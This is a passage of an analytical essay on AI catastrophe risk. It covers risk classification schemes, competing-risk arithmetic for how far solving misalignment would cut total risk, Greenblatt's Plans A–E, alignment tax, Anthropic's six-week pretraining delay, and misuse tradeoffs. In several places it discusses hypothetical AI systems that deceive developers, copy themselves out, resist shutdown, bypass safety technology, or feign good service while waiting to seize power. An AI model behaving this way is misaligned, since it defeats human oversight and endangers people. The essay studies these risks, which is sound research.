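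Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, starts from competition and divides structural risks into three groups by what triggers them. In the first, existing social conditions make an AI system more dangerous, as when a company releases an unsafe model without proper testing because a competitor is close behind. In the second, the technology itself changes what people can do, for example by helping them design a biological weapon. The third group consists of feedback loops. Companies cut corners to stay ahead, governments invest more for national security, and that investment intensifies the commercial race.

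This account explains why a company might skip its tests, but it makes the structural category too broad to show where a technical remedy would work. Kilian holds that most AI risks have structural causes somewhere in their history. That may be true of the biological weapon, but a model that reliably refused to help with the design might still have prevented the attack. Like Clarke and Whittlestone, Kilian allows that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a separate kind of risk. If so, a risk could be called structural even if an engineer could remove most of it.

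### Counting mentions of a risk

One reason to combine the many available schemes is to see which risks come up most often. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing classifications in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. One classification sorts the entries by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the result was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Another sorts them into seven subject areas, such as misinformation and privacy.

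Of the entries that the team could sort by cause, 42 percent described risks as caused by AI systems and 38 percent as caused by human decisions. The rest involved both or did not make the cause clear. Intended and unintended results each accounted for 35 percent. The team suggests that regulators could use training requirements to address risks caused by humans, and technical standards to address those caused by AI systems. Readers could mistake the 42 percent for the share of AI risk that technical measures could address.

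The figures cannot support that conclusion, because they count entries in documents. If an author lists five types of online fraud and one type of AI takeover, fraud gets five entries and takeover gets one, regardless of how likely each is or how many people it would kill. Slattery and colleagues state that the database does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. They also left out documents about only one category of risk, so a long study of scheming would add nothing to the count, while a general survey that mentioned it in one line could add an entry.

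A low count is also a poor guide to a risk's probability. Only 7 percent of the documents covered risks from interactions among several AI systems, and the average document covered 8 of the 24 subtopics in the database. Perhaps these interactions are unlikely to do much harm, or perhaps most authors were writing about chatbots and did not think of them. A developer can still use the database as a checklist to find risks that most documents leave out.

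### The blackout under each scheme

Several labels could fit the imagined blackout, sometimes within the same scheme. The table lists the most natural label in each scheme and how large a part a technical solution appears to play under that label.

| Scheme | Label for the blackout | Apparent role of a technical solution |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | A mistake if the agent did not know the line would fail, or misalignment if it did. The competition behind the release is a structural cause. | Large for the agent's fault, through safety engineering or alignment. Small for the competition. |
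| Hendrycks and co-authors | An organisational risk that an AI race made worse. | Limited. Safety culture and regulation come first. |
| Bengio and colleagues | A malfunction, under reliability. | Large, although existing methods are not reliable enough for critical settings. |
| Critch and Russell | "Bigger than expected", "worse than expected" or willful indifference, depending on what the company foresaw. | Large if the company did not foresee the danger. Secondary if it did. |
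| Kilian | A structural cause that existed before the system, and perhaps part of a feedback loop. | Small, because the pressure to release early would remain. |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unintentional and after deployment. The cause is the AI, a human or both. The subject is poor reliability or competition. | Large if the person sorting the case blames the agent, and small if they blame the company. |

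The technical remedy looks most promising in the schemes that begin with the agent's behaviour, and least promising in those that begin with the company or its rivals. Some labels also depend on facts that an investigator might never establish. The investigator would have to know what information the agent had to tell a mistake from misalignment, and would need evidence of what the company's managers expected when they cancelled the tests to tell a bad surprise from willful indifference.

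Chin tries to avoid choosing a single label by describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI succeeded at something dangerous or failed at something useful, and whether the effects reach outsiders. The blackout was unintentional, involved both a human decision and an AI failure, and hurt people who had no part in the sale. Each of these features suggests its own measures, so nobody has to choose between improving the agent and holding the company accountable. The ratings still take judgement, and some are questionable. For example, Chin rates attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as having "internalized" reach, meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved, although a deliberately released disease could spread far beyond them.

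The label does not determine whether a particular technique would have prevented the blackout. A deception detector would have found nothing if the agent did not know the line was weak. An automatic check that blocked any command above the line's safe limit could have worked whether the agent was ignorant or hostile, provided the check used the right limit and the agent could not switch it off. But the company had already skipped tests it knew how to run, and it might have skipped a new one for the same reason. The electricity supplier could have refused to buy an agent without the check, or a regulator could have required every seller to include it. Either way, the company could have installed the check without losing the sale to a rival that left it out.

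## How much total risk falls when one cause is removed

A technique could prevent the imagined blackout and many worse accidents but still do little to lower the total risk of catastrophe. How far the total falls depends partly on whether another cause later leads to catastrophe in the worlds the technique saves. Similarly, if a drug prevented every fatal heart attack, deaths over the next fifty years would fall by less than the number of heart attacks it prevented, because some of the people it saved would die of cancer in that time. Heart disease and cancer are competing risks, so someone who escapes one remains exposed to the other.

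The calculation below applies this reasoning to existential catastrophe. The formula does not come from a published source, and the numbers are imaginary.

### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 possible futures for the next hundred years, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell. AI leads to an existential catastrophe in 200 of them, so the total risk is 20 percent. In 100 of those 200 futures, the first catastrophe comes from misalignment, in 40 from misuse and in 60 from structural causes. Only one catastrophe can come first, so each future is counted once and the probabilities add up to the total (10 + 4 + 6 = 20 percent).

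Suppose researchers find a solution to misalignment. The developers responsible for 80 percent of the misalignment risk use it, and it works in 90 percent of the cases where they do. It therefore prevents 72 of the 100 misalignment catastrophes. By this simple calculation, total risk falls by 7.2 percentage points.

But those 72 futures still face misuse and structural harm. We can estimate that risk from the 900 futures in which misalignment does not cause a catastrophe first. Misuse or structural harm causes one in 100 of those 900, or one in nine. At that rate, 8 of the 72 futures still end in catastrophe, and the fall in total risk shrinks to 6.4 percentage points.

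The solution may also increase misuse, since obedient AI could be more useful to people who want to do harm. If misuse ends ten more futures as a result, total risk falls by even less, about 5.4 points, from 20 percent to 14.6 percent. The solution's coverage, the fraction of total risk it removes, is then about 27 percent.

The general version uses these quantities:

- *R* is the total probability of catastrophe, and *p* is the probability that the targeted cause strikes first.
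- *a* is adoption, and *e* is the fraction of cases in which the solution works when developers use it.
- *h* is the chance that a saved future ends in some other catastrophe, estimated as (*R* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).
- *s* is spillover, the rise in other risks that the solution causes. It is negative if the solution lowers them.

**Net fall in risk = *a* · *e* · *p* · (1 − *h*) − *s***

**Coverage = net fall / *R***

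In this example, misalignment strikes first in half of the catastrophes, but even a perfect solution that every developer used, with no side effects, would remove only about 44 percent of the risk. The imperfect solution would remove less. Before any spillover, it could remove half of the 20 percent risk only if misalignment made up about 74 percent of that risk. So believing that most AI risk comes from misalignment is not enough to conclude that solving misalignment would remove most AI risk.

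The total would fall further if the solution also reduced other risks, an effect called negative spillover. Without spillover, 28 misalignment catastrophes and 108 others remain after the solution. If aligned AI helped people prevent a third of those 108, 100 catastrophes would remain, half the original total. Defenders of the single-solution claim expect this kind of help.

### When the other dangers are large

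Competing risks matter little if every danger is small. If the total risk is 2 percent, split evenly between misalignment and everything else, only about one in a hundred futures saved from misalignment would end in another catastrophe. If the total is 80 percent, split the same way, two in three would, so a perfect solution to misalignment would lower the total to only 67 percent.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, treated the same structure as a spending problem. Humanity has to survive every danger, so if the dangers are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose it has a 4 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent gives an overall chance of survival of 3.6 percent, while doubling the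 second to 80 percent gives only 3.2 percent.

Most people do not find this intuitive. In experiments, Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 participants to divide an imaginary budget among several independent risks. The participants rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

A reader of Elga's forum post about the work objected that the illustrated task started with a survival chance below 0.1 percent. The reader argued that with realistic risks of 10 percent or less, people could just add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance is worth only 10 percent more than an equal improvement in the second.

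Reducing the largest danger by one point lowers total risk slightly more than reducing a smaller one by the same amount. In the invented example, removing one point of misalignment risk lowers the total by 0.89 points, while removing one point of misuse risk lowers it by 0.83. This is a reason to start with misalignment if it is the largest danger and no harder to reduce, even though solving it would leave more than half of the total risk.

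The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that people can usually treat the importance of an existential risk as "the amount it contributes to total" risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers after seven weeks with the relevant chapter, calls his mathematics of combined risks very solid but objects that he hardly tries to estimate how easily people could reduce each risk. In the formula, *a* and *e* describe what people can do about a danger, while *p* describes the danger itself. A large *p* makes a solution valuable if it works, but it isn't evidence that the solution will work.

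Even *p* can be hard to determine. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" within a century at about 1 in 10, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he did not make clear whether this included misuse or structural harm. Someone who used the figure as the risk from misalignment alone might wrongly count misuse or structural catastrophes among those an alignment solution would prevent.

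The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. According to the EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, this is usually reasonable because the difference in value between extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation is small compared with how far both fall short of what humanity could achieve. It makes an exception for catastrophes that create suffering on an astronomical scale. If solving misalignment saved people from extinction but left them under a permanent, extremely cruel dictatorship, the calculated risk would stay the same, though the outcome might be much worse.

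### Whether saved futures are typical

The estimate that one saved future in nine ends in another catastrophe is exact if misalignment would have struck before the other dangers arrived and if the saved futures are otherwise like the rest. If all the dangers instead ran side by side at steady rates, a saved future would already have survived some of the misuse and structural risk by the time misalignment would have struck. Total risk before spillover would then fall by about 6.8 points instead of 6.4.

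The second assumption is more doubtful. A world that comes close to a misalignment catastrophe may have careless companies, weak regulators or hostile governments racing each other, and any of these could also lead to misuse or war. If three in ten of the saved futures ended in another catastrophe, total risk would fall by only 5 points before spillover. But a narrow escape could frighten governments into controlling AI more strictly, which would make the saved futures safer than average.

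Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe how a successful safety measure might prevent a smaller disaster that could have served as a warning. In their hypothetical case, an AI system in 2030 is capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because no disaster occurs, nobody halts the development of more powerful systems. In 2040 a company releases one that can bypass the safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further development.

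Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident saves its victims and any one accident may do little to make a ban more likely. They recommend that some safety work aim to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban. A deception detector might help, because it could show the public what a system had planned before anyone is killed.

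Their story also shows why *e* has to cover the whole period. The safety technology worked in 2030 but failed in 2040, so it only delayed a catastrophe from misalignment, whereas the formula requires preventing one. A solution might have a 90 percent success rate in tests on present systems but a much lower rate over a century.

Adoption is easy to overestimate for a similar reason. Developers who use a new safety method may be the careful ones, who were already less likely to cause a catastrophe. If 80 percent of developers used the solution but accounted for only half of the misalignment risk, *a* would be 0.5, and total risk would fall by 4 points before spillover.

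### Catastrophes with more than one cause

A catastrophe can need several causes at once, even though sorting catastrophes by what strikes first gives each one a single label. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described disease as the result of a combination of factors that together produce it, and that would not produce it if any one were missing. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* recounts his example of cholera, in which drinking contaminated water makes a person ill only if other factors are also present. But if contaminated water is part of every combination that leads to cholera, it is a necessary cause, and clean water would prevent every case.

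Suppose that 30 of the 100 misalignment catastrophes in the invented example need both a misaligned system and a race that leads a company to release it too early. Removing either cause prevents all 30. Suppose also that all 60 structural catastrophes need the race. Leaving aside competing risks, a perfect solution to misalignment would then prevent 100 of the 200 catastrophes (50 percent), ending the race would prevent 90 (45 percent), and ending misuse would prevent 40 (20 percent). These shares add up to 115 percent.

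The same arithmetic applies when epidemiologists estimate what fraction of a disease is attributable to each cause. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains that these fractions usually add up to more than 100 percent when researchers calculate them one cause at a time. A single heart attack may count as preventable both by treating high blood pressure and by lowering cholesterol. Likewise, in the invented example, ending the race would prevent only 60 more catastrophes once developers had solved misalignment.

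A broadly defined cause can account for almost anything. Levine notes that someone who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could attribute 100 percent of cases to it without learning anything about how to prevent them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an argument about AI with a similar weakness. In this argument, AI poses an existential risk only because of human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk. Since people have other reasons to reduce them anyway, they need not devote many resources to scenarios in which AI takes over.

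The premise may well be true, but "human frailty" covers so much that removing it is hardly a plan. The same argument also applies to the AI system. A takeover requires a system that is both able and disposed to take over, so preventing such systems would stop it however frail people remained. To choose between two necessary causes, people need to know which one they can remove and what that would require.

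Levine therefore wants anyone who talks about eliminating a cause to name the intervention that would do it and ask what else that intervention would change. Better diets and liposuction could both reduce obesity, but their effects on mortality would be very different. Similarly, misalignment could disappear because developers had a training method that reliably made systems obey their owners, or because governments had banned powerful AI. A ban that held would also prevent much of the misuse, while the training method might increase it. The value of *p* is the same in both cases, but the values of *a*, *e* and *s* differ.

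A different problem arises when two causes are each sufficient. For example, a misaligned AI and a terrorist group with an engineered virus might both be about to kill everyone in the same month. Solving misalignment alone would not save anyone, and neither would stopping only the terrorists, but doing both would. The preventable share is therefore zero for each cause when calculated separately. If many catastrophes were like this, the shares would add up to less than 100 percent.

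*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) divides people who became ill because of an exposure into two groups. Without the exposure, the first group would have developed the disease from another cause before the study ended, and the second would have stayed free of it. Of the 72 misalignment catastrophes that the solution prevents, 8 are like the first group, because another cause would still produce a catastrophe, and 64 are like the second.

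Gatto and Campbell also show that two complete causes of a disease are more likely to occur together when they share a factor. In one of their examples, the exposure needs one other factor to cause the disease, and a separate combination of two factors can cause it without the exposure. If each of the three factors is independently present in 40 percent of people, about 6 percent of those exposed have both complete causes. If the two combinations share a factor, so that only two are needed besides the exposure, the figure rises to 16 percent. A race between AI developers might be such a shared factor, because it could lead both to the release of a misaligned system and to a war.

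Nobody has a list of such combinations for AI, let alone their probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are appropriately cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They accept that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk of one pathway to catastrophe, but want researchers to examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before making claims about overall risk.

### When one safeguard is enough

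Cappelen and colleagues have a model of their own in which a single success can save humanity. They consider four ways in which people might survive the development of AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
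- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to four coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. Otherwise, humanity tosses the second, and so on. AI destroys humanity only if all four land tails. The coins may be biased, and each probability is conditional on the earlier coins having landed tails. If each coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

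One of their imaginary forecasters, an "alignment fan", gives the four stages 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chances of preventing destruction, which makes the chance of destruction 21.6 percent. If a technical advance raised this forecaster's chance for alignment from 50 to 95 percent, the chance of destruction would fall to about 2.2 percent. That one advance would have a coverage of 90 percent, as expected under the single-solution claim.

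The result depends on all four layers guarding against the same event, so that one working layer is enough. Misalignment, misuse and structural harm are separate dangers, and surviving one does not protect people from the others. If the four coins instead stood for four dangers, and humanity had a 50 percent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all four would be 6.25 percent.

The alignment layer also requires more than the solution in the invented example. It succeeds only if the systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity, whoever gives the orders. A system that faithfully served a terrorist group would be aligned with the group but would fail this test. The two plateaus protect against both terrorists and rogue AI. Cappelen and colleagues stipulate that a technical plateau rules out systems powerful enough for either to destroy humanity, and a ban that worked would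 do the same. They leave it to the reader to add causes of destruction other than AI.

Layers are still the right model for several safeguards against one danger. Suppose developers who use the solution to misalignment add a second method that works equally often and fails independently of the first, which raises *e* from 0.9 to 0.99. Before spillover, total risk then falls by only 7.0 points instead of 6.4, because the second method does nothing about misuse, structural harm or the developers who use neither method.

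## Misalignment when a solution exists but is not used everywhere

A technical solution should be most effective against misalignment, because the danger comes from the system itself. Suppose researchers found a perfect method of aligning a system with its developer. The system would not deceive its developer or pursue goals it had picked up by accident in training. It also would not copy itself to outside computers or resist being shut down, so the method would prevent the active kind of loss of control, in which a system tries to escape human control.

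A perfect checking method would do less because it would only reveal hidden aims. The developer would still need a better system and might keep using the faulty one, like the imagined company with its constant alarms.

Neither method would prevent careless deployment, as in the Uber crash, or honest mistakes, such as an agent burning out a power line it did not know was weak. People who no longer feared betrayal by their AI systems might also give them more freedom, so each mistake could do more damage.

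In the invented example of 1,000 futures, developers who do not use the method cause 20 of the 100 misalignment catastrophes, and perfecting the method would not prevent any of them. Adoption also has to last. If rivals can match a leading company within a year, the number of developers able to build a dangerous system keeps growing, and each new one has to use the method too. So does anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and trains it further.

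### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much the risk depends on what people are willing to do about it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out four plans and a fifth case with hardly any plan at all. Each assumes less political will than the one before. An AI-generated abstract of the post gives these assumptions:

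- **Plan A:** Countries cooperate closely. They have ten years for extensive investment in safety, and AI's abilities grow slowly and under control.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures one to three years of lead time for focused safety work.
- **Plan C:** The leading AI company is two to nine months ahead and spends that lead on misalignment. It then hands over quickly to AI systems, perhaps by makeshift methods.
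- **Plan D:** The company's leaders give little support. A small internal team has limited computing power, which it uses to get safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

The handover in Plans C and D is the point at which AI systems take over designing and aligning their successors. People would no longer check each step, so the systems would have to be trustworthy by then.

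Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The Plan A figure is 91 percent lower, which is the kind of reduction claimed for a single technical solution, but here it comes from political will, time and research together. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

The gap between the plans reflects differences in technical work as well as adoption. Under Plan A, researchers have a decade to find a solution, while under Plan E they may never find one, leaving nothing to adopt. To isolate the effect of adoption, a forecaster would have to assume the same finished method in every plan and vary only who used it. To test the single-solution claim, the forecaster could assume that the Plan E world already had the method and estimate how far the risk would fall from 75 percent.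 If the method took so little money and effort that even indifferent companies used it, the risk might fall a long way. Someone could therefore accept both of Greenblatt's figures and still believe the single-solution claim.

The figures are also one person's judgement, and other specialists start from very different estimates. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, assuming no further progress on alignment. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, so the two forecasts are not strictly comparable. Still, Dalrymple's estimate of the danger without more progress is about as low as Greenblatt's after ten years of international effort. On Dalrymple's estimate, political will can make much less difference, because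 there is much less risk to remove.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *TASRA*, holds a view closer to Greenblatt's. He thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

Greenblatt considered both how likely and how dangerous each plan was, and concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. If he is right, a fairly small number of people will decide whether the leading developers use a solution.

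He has since helped write a much fuller version of Plan A, *AI 2040*, a scenario which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Any of them could then copy a good alignment method, but they could copy advances in capability just as easily, so the plan depends heavily on the agreement to go slowly. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

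### Cost and competition

The alignment tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in making a system aligned. For example, two companies might sell agents that do office work. One agent stops for a person's approval before each risky step and takes a day to finish a job, while the other never stops and takes an hour. Many customers will buy the faster agent because they can see the difference in speed but not a small difference in the chance of a disaster.

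The delays from using a safety method add up. Suppose a company is 12 weeks ahead of its closest rival and trains three new models a year, and the method adds two weeks to each. The company loses six weeks a year. If the rival skips the method and otherwise keeps pace, the lead is gone in two years, and from then on the most capable system in the world would be one that nobody had aligned. This could happen sooner if both companies use their models for research, since the rival would increasingly have the better research assistant.

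Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, discuss this problem in a supplement that they call a very rough draft. As *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it, the outcome depends on the size of the alignment tax. If the tax is low enough, the leading company can give its method away and its competitors will use it, which leaves a world with many aligned AIs. If the tax stays high, competitors who are racing hard will reject the method, and their systems will probably go rogue. A leader that accepts too high a tax for the sake of safety can also be overtaken.

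Greenblatt and Larsen see three other options for a company with an expensive method. It could stay far enough ahead of everyone else, press for regulation that bars competitors or makes them use the method too, or sabotage competitors' projects. If regulation makes every company use the method, none of them falls behind its rivals by using it. Sabotage could amount to the company taking over the world, so using it to avoid one catastrophe would risk another.

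Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that stops improving its models, lets rivals overtake it and devotes all its resources to safety research that it can share. The obvious weakness is that the rivals might not apply the research properly, although Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a company could find this objection suspiciously convenient. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to the plan, but think people may look back on it as the morally right choice.

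Greenblatt and Larsen's version of Plan C illustrates how little a single willing company can do. The leading company is responsible, is between one and 12 months ahead, and will slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover. It keeps improving its models until they can do AI research and safety research, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. The pause comes late because more capable systems speed up the safety work. Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen write that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. The company intends to use a solution, but it may run out of time before it has one.

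This objection is much weaker against a cheap method. If a check ran in the background for a tiny fraction of a model's running costs, a company would give up almost nothing by using it, and a regulator would meet little resistance in requiring it. Some methods even pay for themselves, because customers prefer an assistant that does what they ask. But customers only reward good behaviour they notice. A system that served them well for years while waiting for a chance to seize power would earn as much as an honest one until it acted. The single-solution claim is therefore much stronger for a method that is cheap as well as effective, though its defenders usually argue for effectiveness and say less about cost.

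### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, delayed pretraining its next model for the sake of safety. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and the company put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers that someone would have to steal to copy the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

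The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postponed dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gave a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research, so its staff could keep finding better ways to build models and use them when the run began.

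The model estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but changing that date was not the main purpose of the delay. Six weeks of extra work on alignment and security could make the next AI model safer even if it arrived on almost the same date, though nobody has estimated how much safer. If the modelled figure is roughly right, such delays give researchers little extra time. But a company may also be able to hold back a training run for safety work and lose only a few days of progress, which makes the practice easier for rivals to copy.

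Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's model gives these waits more effect than the training delay, if developers keep to them throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development:

| Measure | Modelled median delay |
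|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait of 14 days after each model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after each model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. All these estimates depend on one model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland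 says the uncertainty is wide.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's call for a slower pace to braking to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. After seeing the actual commitment, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

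*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt one company's published safety methods and compete to look responsible. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible route to adoption for practices that are less of a burden than losing good researchers. But the account comes from the company that benefits from the theory, and Amodei gives no figures. He accepts that competition can also push standards down, and that a company staying in front to lead by example speeds up the whole field.

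Many people at frontier AI companies doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. In July 2026, 1,386 of these companies' employees signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

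Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Much of their disagreement is about how close researchers are to a solution. If a reliable method is a year or two away, a leading country might develop it while still ahead and then have to get others to use it. If the method is ten years away, the country will probably lose its lead before finding it.

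### Critch's argument about social models

The methods that developers adopt most eagerly are the ones that make AI more useful, and this creates a problem of its own. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Andrew Critch, who wrote *TASRA* with Russell, gave three examples:

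- An obedient AI can help its user write the code for an unsafe AI.
- Interpretability tools show developers what they are building, which helps them build it faster.
- A truthful AI can correctly answer questions from someone who is building something dangerous.

Critch added that progress in alignment almost always brings powerful AI closer. As soon as companies can make a system do what they want, they use it to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own engineers. He did not think speed was always bad, because AI that arrived late, after the world had built up a huge stock of computing power, might advance more abruptly. He advised building a social model, meaning a prediction of how particular companies and governments would use a piece of research, before calling the research safe.

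David Krueger, the critic of the "accident vs. misuse" division, describes a related danger in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. A badly aligned system is not useful, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge before it is trustworthy. Krueger calls this stretch the "ditch of danger". He imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer personally faces only a one-in-a-million chance of dying.

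Even if a finished alignment solution would prevent misalignment, developers will probably reach it through a series of imperfect methods. Each of these makes systems more tempting to deploy before they are safe, so the risk depends heavily on how long developers take to get from the first of these methods to the finished solution.

One reader of Critch's post objected that if an aligned AI does what its user wants and destroys the world, people should say that alignment succeeded and things went wrong anyway. The same reader thought that Critch's argument depends on which danger one considers larger. Someone who fears AI with badly specified goals much more than AI that obeys the wrong people can reasonably expect work on obedience to help, even if it brings powerful AI closer. Another reader agreed that controllable AI could still end in disaster, but argued that almost no human misuse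 could be worse than a superintelligence completely out of control.

Given these replies, the dispute is about whether the solution would add more risk than it removes. In the invented example, the imperfect solution to misalignment lowers total risk by 6.4 percentage points before spillover. To make the solution harmful on balance, the extra speed and the misuse of obedient systems would have to add more than 6.4 points. Critch's examples make it likely that they would add some risk. The spread of AI coding assistants supports his point that companies quickly put obedient systems to work, but it is not evidence of how much danger the extra speed creates.

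A different reply was that alignment research might avoid the problem by aiming at human flourishing instead of obedience, since a system that cared about everyone would be less useful to a tyrant. Critch shared that aim but answered that nobody can tell whether purely technical research will serve it without predicting how people will use the result. Another reader suggested that a system could study what people value and align itself to what it found. If human values were a matter of fact and largely the same across cultures, the result might hardly depend on who started the process. The reader admitted that these were strong assumptions. A developer would still have to choose to build such a system instead of one that followed the developer's orders.

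Another reader warned against using Critch's argument as an excuse to give up alignment research, because staying out of it would be little comfort if powerful AI arrived anyway and nobody knew how to align it. This reader wanted researchers to look for work that helps alignment more than capabilities, but conceded that it is very hard to guess which work that is. One proposal was to publicly demonstrate what dangerous models can do, for example by showing how easily someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. But another participant pointed out that such work is valuable because anyone can read it. A company that kept the same findings to itself could use them to get around the safeguards.

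## Misuse of AI systems that do what they are told

Solving alignment could raise or lower the risk of misuse, depending on whose intentions AI systems follow. Suppose an extortionist asks an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers. An unreliable agent may spoil the plan by misunderstanding it or pursuing its own goal, while an agent aligned with the extortionist will try to carry it out. If the agent is aligned with a developer who forbids such attacks, it will refuse, and the extortionist will have to trick it or find another agent.

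Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) argues that humanity could solve alignment and still face catastrophe because of how people choose to use AI. It counts reckless deployment as misuse, whereas this section counts only deliberate misuse. That still includes cases as different as a criminal who rents an AI agent and a government that uses AI to make its rule permanent.

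### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They have in mind a future AGI that does virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Such a system could dominate humanity, either for its own ends or for the people who direct it.
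2. People can use it for a long and complicated plan only if it reliably does what they want. A would-be dictator could not count on a misaligned system, however dangerous it was.
3. Alignment techniques make systems more predictable and more useful, and they do this for malicious operators as well as for decent ones.
4. Some of the people with access will be malicious, and AI companies have not found a way to stop them from misusing models.

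The second step is weaker for short tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a partly aligned system might be obedient enough for a single catastrophic act. The extortionist needs an agent that obeys for a few hours, and today's agents already follow instructions well enough for many tasks of that length. Someone planning a coup needs systems that obey for months or years, even when they could take power for themselves. Further progress on alignment would therefore probably increase the risk of coups more than the risk of one-off attacks.

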